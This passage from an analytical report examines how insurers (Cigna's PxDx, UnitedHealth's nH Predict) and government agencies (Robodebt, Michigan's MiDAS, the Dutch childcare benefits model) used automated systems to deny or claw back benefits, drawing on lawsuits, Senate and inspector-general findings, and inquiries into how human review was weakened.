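The claim for benefits failed for all six plaintiffs because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three also lacked standing for the other two claims, which challenged the use of PxDx, because a plaintiff in federal court needs an injury traceable to the conduct she challenges. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter listing the codes and the coverage policy, and that Cigna's records held no such letters for Suzanne Kisting-Leung, Cristina Thornhill or Amanda Bredlow. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge found no genuine dispute that PxDx had played no part in these three women's denials. Cigna had already said in 2023 that it could not confirm that PxDx had affected the first plaintiffs (Medical Economics,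 2023). Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, was therefore challenging a denial that PxDx did not make, which suggests how hard it is for patients to tell what kind of process turned them down.

Judge Drozd was much less receptive to Cigna's reading of its own plans. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise of a decision by a medical director because medical directors used the system to issue the denials. Courts often defer to a plan administrator's interpretation, but he held that this one would fail even under the most deferential standard. He wrote that the plan's wording plainly rules out having an algorithm decide while a medical director merely "pushes the button". He also found that if doctors spend 1.2 seconds on a request, as alleged, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

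His reading of "medical director" is a legal conclusion that will matter if the facts turn out as the plaintiffs allege, but the 1.2-second figure is still an allegation.

The judge gave an economic reason for letting the California claim proceed. Federal law overrides many state rules on employer plans, but not those that regulate insurance. He concluded that California's rule requiring a licensed professional to make medical decisions does regulate insurance, because Californians can no longer accept decisions by anyone or anything else in return for a lower premium.

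The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint and went ahead with the remaining claims. In its answer, Cigna (2025) admitted that it had used PxDx on claims from Randall Rentsch in 2016 and Abdulhussein Abbas in 2023, and had refused to cover some of the services. Abbas left the case on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh as the only named plaintiffs. Only Dababneh still has the California claim.

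By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Its witnesses testify once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut, which Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) lists as filed in November 2023. The two sides agreed on a new timetable, subject to the judge's approval, in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs would have until 29 October 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue for everyone in their position. Cigna's opposition would be due on 11 January 2027, the plaintiffs' reply on 15 March and any remaining motions by 17 May. No court has ruled on the merits, and an earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

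Class certification will depend on how much the denials had in common. Cigna argues that the reasons for refusal differ from claim to claim, so a court can't try the claims together. The plaintiffs reply that Cigna used one process to refuse all their claims, without considering any of them individually.

### The robo-signing precedent

American mortgage companies had a comparable scandal in 2010. To foreclose on a home in many states, a lender had to give the court an affidavit in which an employee swore to personal knowledge of the debt. Employees were signing these in bulk without reading the loan files, which became known as robo-signing. One employee of the lender GMAC testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute. In February 2012, five of the largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The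 settlement also covered other abuses.

The mortgage companies said that most of the borrowers were in default, much as Cigna says it had a right to deny the claims. That did little to defend the affidavits, because a signer who swore to knowledge he didn't have had made a false statement whether or not the borrower owed the money. Cigna's doctors make no sworn statements to a court, so the plaintiffs have to show that a plan or a statute entitled patients to more than a signature. This is why the judge's reading of "medical director" is so important to them.

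The 2012 settlement required signers to review the evidence behind an affidavit, and it barred servicers from paying volume-based incentives that encourage haste. Cigna's monthly scorecards also measured volume, but ProPublica did not report that the doctors' pay depended on them.

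## Targets that tie reviewers to a prediction: nH Predict and Medicare Advantage

Cigna's monthly scorecards measured how fast its doctors worked. An employer can also score reviewers on how closely their cases follow the software's prediction, which discourages disagreement more directly. UnitedHealth Group, whose UnitedHealthcare business is one of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, is defending a proposed class action over this kind of pressure. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages older patients' care after they leave the hospital and uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long they will need it. The health news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth's goal for 2023 was to keep stays within 1% of the estimate. UnitedHealth says that only doctors deny coverage and that they don't rely on the program.

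### Why a fixed payment rewards shorter stays

A Medicare Advantage plan receives a set amount for each member. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), each plan sends the government a yearly bid with its projected, risk-adjusted monthly cost per member, and the government compares the bid with a local benchmark. A plan that bids below the benchmark returns part of the difference and spends the rest on extra benefits for members. Once the amount is set, an extra week in a nursing facility adds to the plan's costs but not to its income.

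Post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay, is expensive. In 2023 traditional Medicare, in which the government pays providers directly, paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. If a Medicare Advantage plan pays a facility $600 a day and a patient goes home three days early, the plan keeps $1,800, less the cost of any care at home. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, reports that the inspector general of the US health department saw a financial incentive for plans to refuse skilled nursing and approve home care instead. For-profit plans were more likely than non-profit ones to refuse skilled nursing.

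Some early discharges are justified. A facility paid by the day has a reason to keep patients too long, and Medicare covers skilled nursing only for people who need skilled care daily and can't practically get it elsewhere. Congress also wanted private plans to control costs, as UnitedHealth points out in its court filings.

### How an estimate can steer a decision

nH Predict compares a patient with similar patients from the past. Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, describes it in a sworn declaration filed with UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It estimates the length of the stay, the function the patient will regain, the intensity of therapy, the risk of a return to hospital and the help needed at home. Its data come only from stays in skilled nursing facilities, and Druga says naviHealth uses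 it only for those. Care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, can use the estimate to arrange home care or safety equipment before a patient leaves.

They also use it to help set when they will next review whether the patient still needs to be there. This lets the program influence coverage even if it never decides anything. Suppose two patients both need 24 days of care, but the program projects 16 days for the first and 24 for the second. The coordinator reviews the first patient every two days from day 14 to day 22, and the second only on day 22. If each review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending coverage, the first patient has a 23% risk of losing it too early and the second has a 5% risk, even though the reviewers are equally careful with both.

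Timing reviews this way makes sense because coordinators on a single schedule for everyone would spend time on patients who plainly needed weeks more care and be late to reach some who were ready to leave. Druga says the coordinator is ultimately responsible for the schedule and sets it by clinical judgment.

### The 1% goal

The goal that STAT reported would leave little room for that judgment. Hilton (2026) reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that STAT cited internal documents in which managers wanted clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected 16-day stay, 1% is less than four hours. Nobody can predict individual recoveries that closely from past patients, so if the goal applied to each patient, staff could meet it regularly only by timing discharges to match the estimate.

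A goal for the average stay would be looser. A coordinator with 20 patients, each projected to stay 16 days, would have 320 projected days and a margin of 3.2 days. She could approve eight extra days for one patient only if the others left a total of about five days earlier than projected.

A reviewer with a throughput target can disagree with the software as long as she does it quickly. If her target is to match the prediction, any disagreement counts against her, even if she is right. Such a target can also hide the software's mistakes. If patients leave on the projected day because their coverage ends, the projections look accurate. If developers then train the software on those stays, it will project the same stays for similar patients, even if they need more care. There is no public evidence that this happened with nH Predict.

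Internal documents are good evidence of what managers wanted but weaker evidence of what coordinators did. In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth disciplines or dismisses employees who depart from the program's recommendations. A UnitedHealth spokesperson told Hilton's publication that the tool suggests care and helps patients and families plan, and that medical directors make coverage decisions.

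### Who may deny

UnitedHealth says that coordinators and prior authorization reviewers can approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that a patient meets Medicare's criteria, they refer the case to a medical director, a doctor who examines the patient's clinical information and decides. New medical directors get eight to twelve weeks of training. UnitedHealth has agreed to produce documents showing that their pay doesn't depend on how many requests they approve or deny.

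Only a doctor can therefore issue a denial on medical grounds, but coordinators decide which cases she reviews. Suppose she denies 40% of them. If coordinators refer 10 of every 100 patients, she denies four. If a target leads them to refer 20 similar patients, she denies eight without changing her standards. A target for coordinators could thus raise the number of denials.

UnitedHealth's lawyers write that medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to deny prior authorization, but the sworn evidence is narrower. In the paragraph they cite, Druga says only that from 2019 until May 2023, reviewers ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request for skilled nursing to a medical director. Elsewhere she swears, in the present tense, that naviHealth does not use these reports to deny care. A doctor who had the report could have ignored it, but automation bias can affect people who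 believe they are deciding independently. Druga does not explain why the practice ended in May 2023, two months after STAT's first article and the same month a Senate inquiry began.

According to the February 2026 filing, naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and reviewers. About 1,500 handle continuing stays and 460 handle prior authorization. naviHealth also has the equivalent of about 122 full-time medical directors, or roughly one for every 16 coordinators and reviewers.

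These numbers show that UnitedHealth has not replaced its reviewers with a program. They don't show how carefully anyone reads, because the filing doesn't give the number of cases per doctor, as the leaked Cigna spreadsheet did. If each coordinator and reviewer refers one case a day, each doctor gets about 16 and has half an hour for each in an eight-hour day. If they refer five a day, each doctor has six minutes per case. The headcount is also for 2026, while the named plaintiffs' denials date from 2022 to March 2024, and some of these employees work on other insurers' cases.

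### What the Senate investigators found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is the best public evidence from inside the companies. Majority staff based it on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. The report represents the majority party, but the company documents it quotes don't depend on the staff's opinions.

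UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. During those years it was introducing several kinds of automation. In April 2021 a company committee approved "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization" after hearing that it cut the average review by six to ten minutes. At the hypothetical nurse's $100 an hour, that saves $10 to $17 a case. A doctor or nurse still had to verify that the main evidence was acceptable. Reviews may have been faster because the software found the right page sooner, or because the reviewer read less of the file.

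In early 2021, another committee considered an "Auto Authorization Model" that had produced "faster handle times" and more denials in tests. According to the minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence against coverage that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

This explanation may be right. Tired reviewers approve some requests that don't meet the criteria, and software that finds the decisive sentence in a long file would correct those mistakes. But reviewers would also deny more requests if the software highlighted only the evidence against approval. Doctors who hadn't seen the software's output would have to review the extra denials to determine which explanation is right.

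In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group explored whether machine learning could predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal, and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to find and correct wrongful denials, or to correct only the denials patients were likely to contest.

According to the documents, CVS calculated in a May 2019 presentation that refusing prior authorization for inpatient facilities had saved it more than $660 million in the previous year, mostly through "denied admissions". When CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals", the model threatened profits by approving too many requests that CVS thought should be denied. In April 2021 CVS introduced an AI-based programme to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities. It first expected to save about $4 million a year, but within seven months it projected savings of more than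 $77 million over three years from an expanded version.

CVS also planned to reduce the number of prior authorizations, but by March 2022 it had "de-prioritized" the plan because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Cost pressure led Cigna to replace an expensive process with a cheaper one, but it led CVS to keep a step in which it could refuse care, because that step saved more than it cost. CVS's post-acute denial rate stayed fairly stable, but the number of post-acute requests subject to prior authorization rose by 57.5%, while its membership grew by roughly 40%. Some of the savings came from refusing care that patients didn't need, so the savings don't measure wrongful denials.

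### The Inspector General's figures

In June 2026 the health department's inspector general published two reviews of prior authorization decisions from June 2024. The reviews cover 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrolment, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that the 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, with rates ranging from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials appealed. naviHealth processed half of all the requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed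 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. The denial rate was 40% for people already living in nursing homes and 11% for everyone else.

For the more expensive facilities, the three largest insurers denied requests at higher rates than most of their peers. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that when patients appealed, insurers reversed 36% of denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. The company figures in the table come from Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* and from two letters that two senators sent in July 2026. The letter to UnitedHealthcare is from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), and the letter to Humana is published in the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage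 Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

| Facility | Average Medicare payment per stay, 2023 | UnitedHealthcare's denial rate, June 2024 | Humana's denial rate, June 2024 | Comparison | naviHealth's use of nH Predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | $16,000 | 12.9% | 13.5% | 12% (all 19 insurers) | During stays; not for admission since May 2023 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 66% | 72% | 41% (16 smaller insurers) | None |
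| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 71% | 72% | 42% (16 smaller insurers) | None |

CVS denied 80% of requests for long-term care hospitals, the highest rate of the three.

The earlier formula for L, what an uncorrected error costs the insurer, also applies to skilled nursing. With a $16,000 stay, an 18% appeal rate, a 95% reversal rate, $300 to handle an appeal and no penalty, L is about −$13,200, compared with −$510 for Dana Reyes's scan. The true figure is closer to zero, because a patient refused skilled nursing usually needs cheaper care instead.

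The inspector general asked the federal agency that runs Medicare to collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor, and to find out why denial rates varied so much. The agency neither agreed nor disagreed.

### Did the software cause the denials?

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019, the year naviHealth took over much of the work. The timing is consistent with nH Predict having raised the rate, but naviHealth also brought its own staff, training and procedures, any of which could have raised it without nH Predict.

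Several other facts suggest that nH Predict doesn't fully explain the denials. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates in 2024 were highest for the two kinds of facility where, according to Druga's sworn account, naviHealth doesn't use the program. The 22.7% rate for 2022 covers all post-acute care, while the rate for skilled nursing alone was 12.6%, so other kinds of care must have been denied more often. The skilled nursing rate did not fall after naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports for admissions in May 2023. It was 12.9% in June 2024, which is practically unchanged, since a single month's rate can easily differ that much from a full year's. If the reports had been causing the denials, stopping them should have lowered the rate, unless something else raised it at the same time.

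Humana's record suggests that people can produce a similar rise. Its denial rate for long-term care hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after it stressed to reviewers in training sessions that this was a "high-cost intervention". The Senate staff had no evidence of how much Humana used automation to deny requests. Humana had also relaxed some requirements during the pandemic, which may account for part of the later increase.

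All these figures concern admission, but a length-of-stay target affects patients who have already been admitted. Its effect would show up in the dates their coverage ended, for which there are no comparable public figures. In their July 2026 letter, the senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients in skilled nursing facilities had received notices ending their coverage, how long they had been there, and how many had appealed. With those numbers from before and after the 1% goal, an analyst could compare similar patients and see whether their stays had moved closer to the projections.

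### The lawsuits

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). A similar proposed class action, filed in Kentucky that December, alleges that Humana also used nH Predict to cut off care. Humana has contracted with naviHealth since 2017.

The Lokken plaintiffs say that in most of their cases UnitedHealth ended coverage after 8 to 19 days, although their own doctors thought they needed more care. They also allege a 90% error rate, based on denials that were appealed. These claims are untested, and UnitedHealth disputes some of the particulars. For example, the plaintiffs say UnitedHealth refused Frank Perry inpatient rehabilitation, but UnitedHealth says its records show that it approved it.

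In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs pursue breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make decisions about care. The remaining question is whether the company kept to that, which the court can answer without deciding whether any patient needed more therapy.

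The wording is easier for UnitedHealth to satisfy than Cigna's promise of a decision by a medical director, because coordinators are clinical staff too. The plaintiffs' main argument fails if the evidence shows that a doctor examined each file and judged it independently. If it shows that staff had to follow the projection, the court will have to decide whether people who weren't really free to disagree made a decision.

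Much therefore depends on which documents the plaintiffs can get. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on their requests (*Order*, 2026).

| Subject | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claims policies | Policies and training for skilled nursing facilities since 2017; documents analysing or discussing nH Predict | Documents on rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, and on compliance with general medical standards |
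| Design of nH Predict | Its goals and expected benefits, and the names of its developers | Data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings from those claims | The companies' value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into nH Predict or AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations |
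| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline of post-acute coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Internal oversight | The AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| Notices ending coverage | Names of the staff involved for 300 patients, and of everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | Names of the staff involved for all patients |

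Without the data and source code, the plaintiffs will find it hard to test nH Predict's accuracy. The staff records matter more for a contract claim about who made the decisions. UnitedHealth had argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care, but Elkins found documents about those measures directly relevant. Those documents should show whether the 1% goal existed in the form STAT described, and what happened to coordinators who missed it.

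UnitedHealth got an extension until 29 April 2026 to hand over the documents. That month the plaintiffs disclosed a new theory of damages, alleging that the company had obtained inflated rates by misleading the government in its bids. UnitedHealth calls this baseless and asked to add a defence under the filed rate doctrine, which bars common-law challenges to rates that a regulator has approved. Elkins's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed the change on 1 September, and UnitedHealth Group then filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

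No court has certified a class or ruled on the merits. In May, Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to move for class certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In September she moved the plaintiffs' expert deadline to 14 October and told the parties to propose changes to the other dates. As of August, neither side had taken a deposition about the facts, so no lawyer had questioned a coordinator or medical director under oath in the case.

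## Abolishing the check: benefits agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands

Cigna and UnitedHealth both kept a doctor in the decision to refuse payment. Australia's welfare department and Michigan's unemployment agency went further and used software to determine that people owed money, often without anyone examining their files. The Dutch tax authority kept its reviewers but didn't tell them why the software had selected a file. All three agencies were trying to recover money that people had already received and often spent, so a mistake left someone with a debt. The evidence on these schemes comes from inquiries, courts and the agencies' own re-examinations, and it is better than the pleadings and leaked documents available for the insurers.

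### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

Australians on income support report their earnings each fortnight, and their payments fall as those earnings rise. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with the earnings that employers gave the tax office. An overview by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, describes how the department used the comparison before 2015 (reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). Each year the department picked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file and contacted the recipient to look for a simple explanation. If there wasn't one, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay information before the department raised any debt.

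The scheme later known as Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and dropped most of these steps. The department sent recipients a letter asking them to go online and explain the discrepancy. If a recipient didn't reply or couldn't disprove the tax office's figure, software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given and calculated a debt from that, often with a 10% penalty. Recipients now had to find the pay records themselves, for jobs they had held up to five years earlier. The department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had gone out of business.

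The department wanted as little contact with recipients as possible, because staff time would reduce the savings. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could expect the software to average the income of most of the others. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of reviews its officers had previously done in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

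### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then has no work and claims benefits for the next 13. She reports her income correctly. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 during the financial year. The software divides this by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing.

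Under a simplified rule, she would get A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She was entitled to the full A$500 in each fortnight without work. With an imaginary income of A$1,000, her entitlement falls to A$50, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. She owes nothing but gets a bill for A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty.

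Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, or if her employer had reported the exact dates she worked. But employers only had to give the financial year. The method therefore worked worst for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits. Replying to the letter didn't necessarily help. If she logged on and correctly confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 from that employer, the software still averaged the figure and raised the debt.

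Putting a person back into the process would not have been enough to fix this. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, but its staff still relied on the tax office's figure if the recipient didn't respond. Before 2015, compliance officers could catch the error because their job included getting the employer's records.

### What the department expected to save

The government announced Robodebt in its 2015 budget as part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from 866,857 discrepancies in three years of old records, which officials thought would yield A$1.1 billion before costs, or about A$1,270 per discrepancy. Compliance officers reviewing 20,000 files a year would have needed 43 years to check them all.

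Staff costs only partly explain why the department gave up the old check. If a manual review had cost A$300, an invented but plausible figure, reviewing every discrepancy would have cost A$260 million and left A$840 million of the forecast. The forecast was at greater risk from reviewers finding no debt in many of the files. The commission pointed out that a discrepancy didn't always mean an overpayment, and that the files officers had already reviewed had probably yielded most of the recoverable money. Officials had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size.

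Some of the staff savings also disappeared. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many workers on short-term contracts and from labour-hire firms to deal with enquiries.

### The warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, gave the first warning in late 2014, before the scheme existed. They advised that averaging might be unlawful, because the law based benefits on a person's actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the following month said it wouldn't. The proposal also didn't mention averaging, and falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income.

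By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry, and officials gave him a false account of how the department had dealt with the 2014 legal advice. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report for years afterwards as proof that Robodebt was legal.

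Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Several of its members ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected the debts in those cases but didn't appeal the rulings or change the scheme. It could do this without public attention because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. In August 2018, an outside law firm wrote in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the department responsible for policy never had the draft finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had advised that averaged income couldn't establish a debt without further evidence.

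The royal commission found that officials had gone to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings", and that some had been dishonest. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined six people the royal commission had referred to it. It cleared four and found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues preparing the 2015 proposal and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence.

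### What Robodebt cost

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Justice Beach, 2026). In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected through averaging and cancel the rest.

The royal commission estimated that the scheme cost the government A$971 million in total and saved it A$406 million, according to the prime minister's remarks at the press conference transcribed in Shorten's *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The net loss was A$565 million. The government had extended the scheme to cover more years and eventually hoped to save A$4.7 billion, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*.

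These estimates predate the largest compensation payment. A class action settled for about A$112 million in 2021, but the royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The two sides signed a second settlement in September 2025, and Beach approved it in June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. Adding this to the commission's figure brings the net loss to about A$1.1 billion.

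Many of the people the government collected unlawful debts from can now take a fixed payment of A$1,750 without providing evidence. Those who want more must document their losses, and the court expects the last of them to get their money by the end of July 2028.

### MiDAS: the cases a computer decided alone

In 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to identify fraud and assess penalties. Because of a fault in how it imported data, the system often accused people without having all the information it needed, according to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions.

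In August 2015, state officials were still saying that MiDAS saved money and rooted out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). That month the agency stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings on its own. By then the system had flagged 53,633 cases, and the state re-examined them in stages.

| Cases re-examined | Number | Share the state found wrong |
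|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Flagged by the computer, with some staff involvement (first half of the review) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final total for people who had not appealed | More than 62,000 | About 70% |

The first row comes from the Associated Press (2017), the second from the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the third from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The 93% error rate applies only to cases in which no person took part, though news reports often give it as the rate for MiDAS as a whole.

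Staff may have halved the error rate, but the agency didn't assign cases to them at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. "Some staff involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a click. Even where staff had taken part, the state reversed 47.5% of the accusations it re-examined, which is a terrible error rate for findings of fraud.

The reasons for the reversals help explain why staff missed so much. In 72% of the reversed cases with staff involvement, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged annual ones. A worker might earn $1,000 a week for six weeks, lose her job and claim benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Averaging gives her $462 in each of the 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden earnings during the seven weeks she claimed benefits. An employee who looks at the same averaged figure will reach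 the same result as the computer. The reversals that didn't involve averaging make up only about 13% of the cases re-examined.

The final review is unusually informative because it included people who had not appealed, who are missing from the insurers' reversal rates. The agency went back to people who had accepted a finding of fraud, or had never understood or received it, and reversed about 44,000 findings. Judging MiDAS by successful appeals would have missed all of those errors. The agency said it was refunding $20.8 million.

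### The Bauserman case

People accused by MiDAS had often lost wages, tax refunds and other assets before they could contest the finding. Grant Bauserman and others sued the agency, claiming it had taken their property without due process. State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) describes two rulings by the Michigan Supreme Court. In 2019 the court allowed the case to go ahead, but only for people whose money the state had first collected on or after 9 March 2015. This excluded anyone who had started paying during roughly the first 17 months of the system.

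In July 2022 the court held, four to three, that the plaintiffs could seek money from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that if the state violates those rights, "it is liable for the harm it causes", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A ruling like this raises the expected cost of an error for an agency deciding whether to pay for review, but this one came seven years after Michigan's agency had stopped making these decisions automatically.

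Michigan settled for $20 million, and a judge approved the agreement in January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people shared the money, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. The state had reversed findings against almost 15 times as many people.

### The Netherlands: a reviewer without a reason

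The Dutch tax authority, which pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare, used a "risk classification model" to score applications by how likely they were to contain inaccuracies, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model adjusted its scoring over time in response to past cases. When an application got a high risk score, a civil servant had to review the file by hand, but Amnesty found that the civil servant got no information about why the score was high.

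On an organisation chart, this is human review of every flagged case. But the civil servant had the file without an explanation, so she knew only that the model had flagged the case and couldn't check whether it had done so for a good reason. The reviewer of Dana Reyes's scan had almost the opposite problem, with a plausible explanation on the screen and little reason to open the file.

Even careful reviewers could produce a discriminatory result. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 Dutch parents and 10,000 foreign parents apply, and a thorough reader would find a fault in 30% of each group's files. The model flags 1% of the Dutch parents and 5% of the foreign ones, so reviewers find faults in 30 Dutch files and 150 foreign files. Each finding may be correct, yet foreign parents are five times as likely to lose their benefits for the same kind of mistake. If the developers treat unread files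 as faultless when they update the model, foreign parents will appear to make five times as many mistakes, and the model will flag even more of them. Amnesty describes a loop of this kind, in which the model increasingly singled out people without Dutch nationality.

A daycare centre in Almere noticed that half of its parents had lost their benefit and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds, a pattern no reviewer could have seen from one file. A childminding agency in Eindhoven separately noticed that a tax official was keeping records on parents with dual nationality. Both went to the Dutch privacy regulator, DutchNews.nl (2019) reports. The regulator later ruled that treating dual nationality as a potential risk was illegal and discriminatory, and fined the tax office €2.75 million. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022)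 reports a second fine, of €3.7 million, for a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters.

The model was only one cause of the scandal. According to BTW Media's summary, a parliamentary inquiry in 2024 also blamed political pressure for tougher enforcement, laws that left officials little room for judgment, and courts that let harsh outcomes stand. Even a reviewer who knew exactly why the model had flagged a family might have had to apply a rule that severely punished a small mistake.

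### Savings, repayments and delay

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human check | Removed from most cases | None in 22,427 cases, some in about 28,000 | Kept, but without the reason for the flag |
| Savings | A$406 million, against costs of A$971 million | Officials said it saved money; amount unclear | Unclear |
| Repayment and compensation | A$746 million refunded by the commission's count; settlements of A$112 million and up to A$548.5 million | $20.8 million in refunds; $20 million settlement | €30,000 or more for each parent recognised as a victim |
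| How long it ran | About four years and four months | About 22 months for fully automated findings | Years, before it became public in 2018 |
| Who exposed it | Recipients, welfare groups, tribunal members, journalists | Claimants' advocates and lawyers, a congressman | A daycare centre, a childminding agency, journalists |

Repayments can understate or overstate the harm. In Michigan, most of the people with reversed findings got nothing from the settlement. Despite warnings from officials, the Dutch finance ministry paid at least 20,000 parents who weren't really victims of the scandal, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The article relays a newspaper investigation based on seven sources and internal documents. At €30,000 each, those payments total at least €600 million, almost a hundred times the two privacy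 fines combined.

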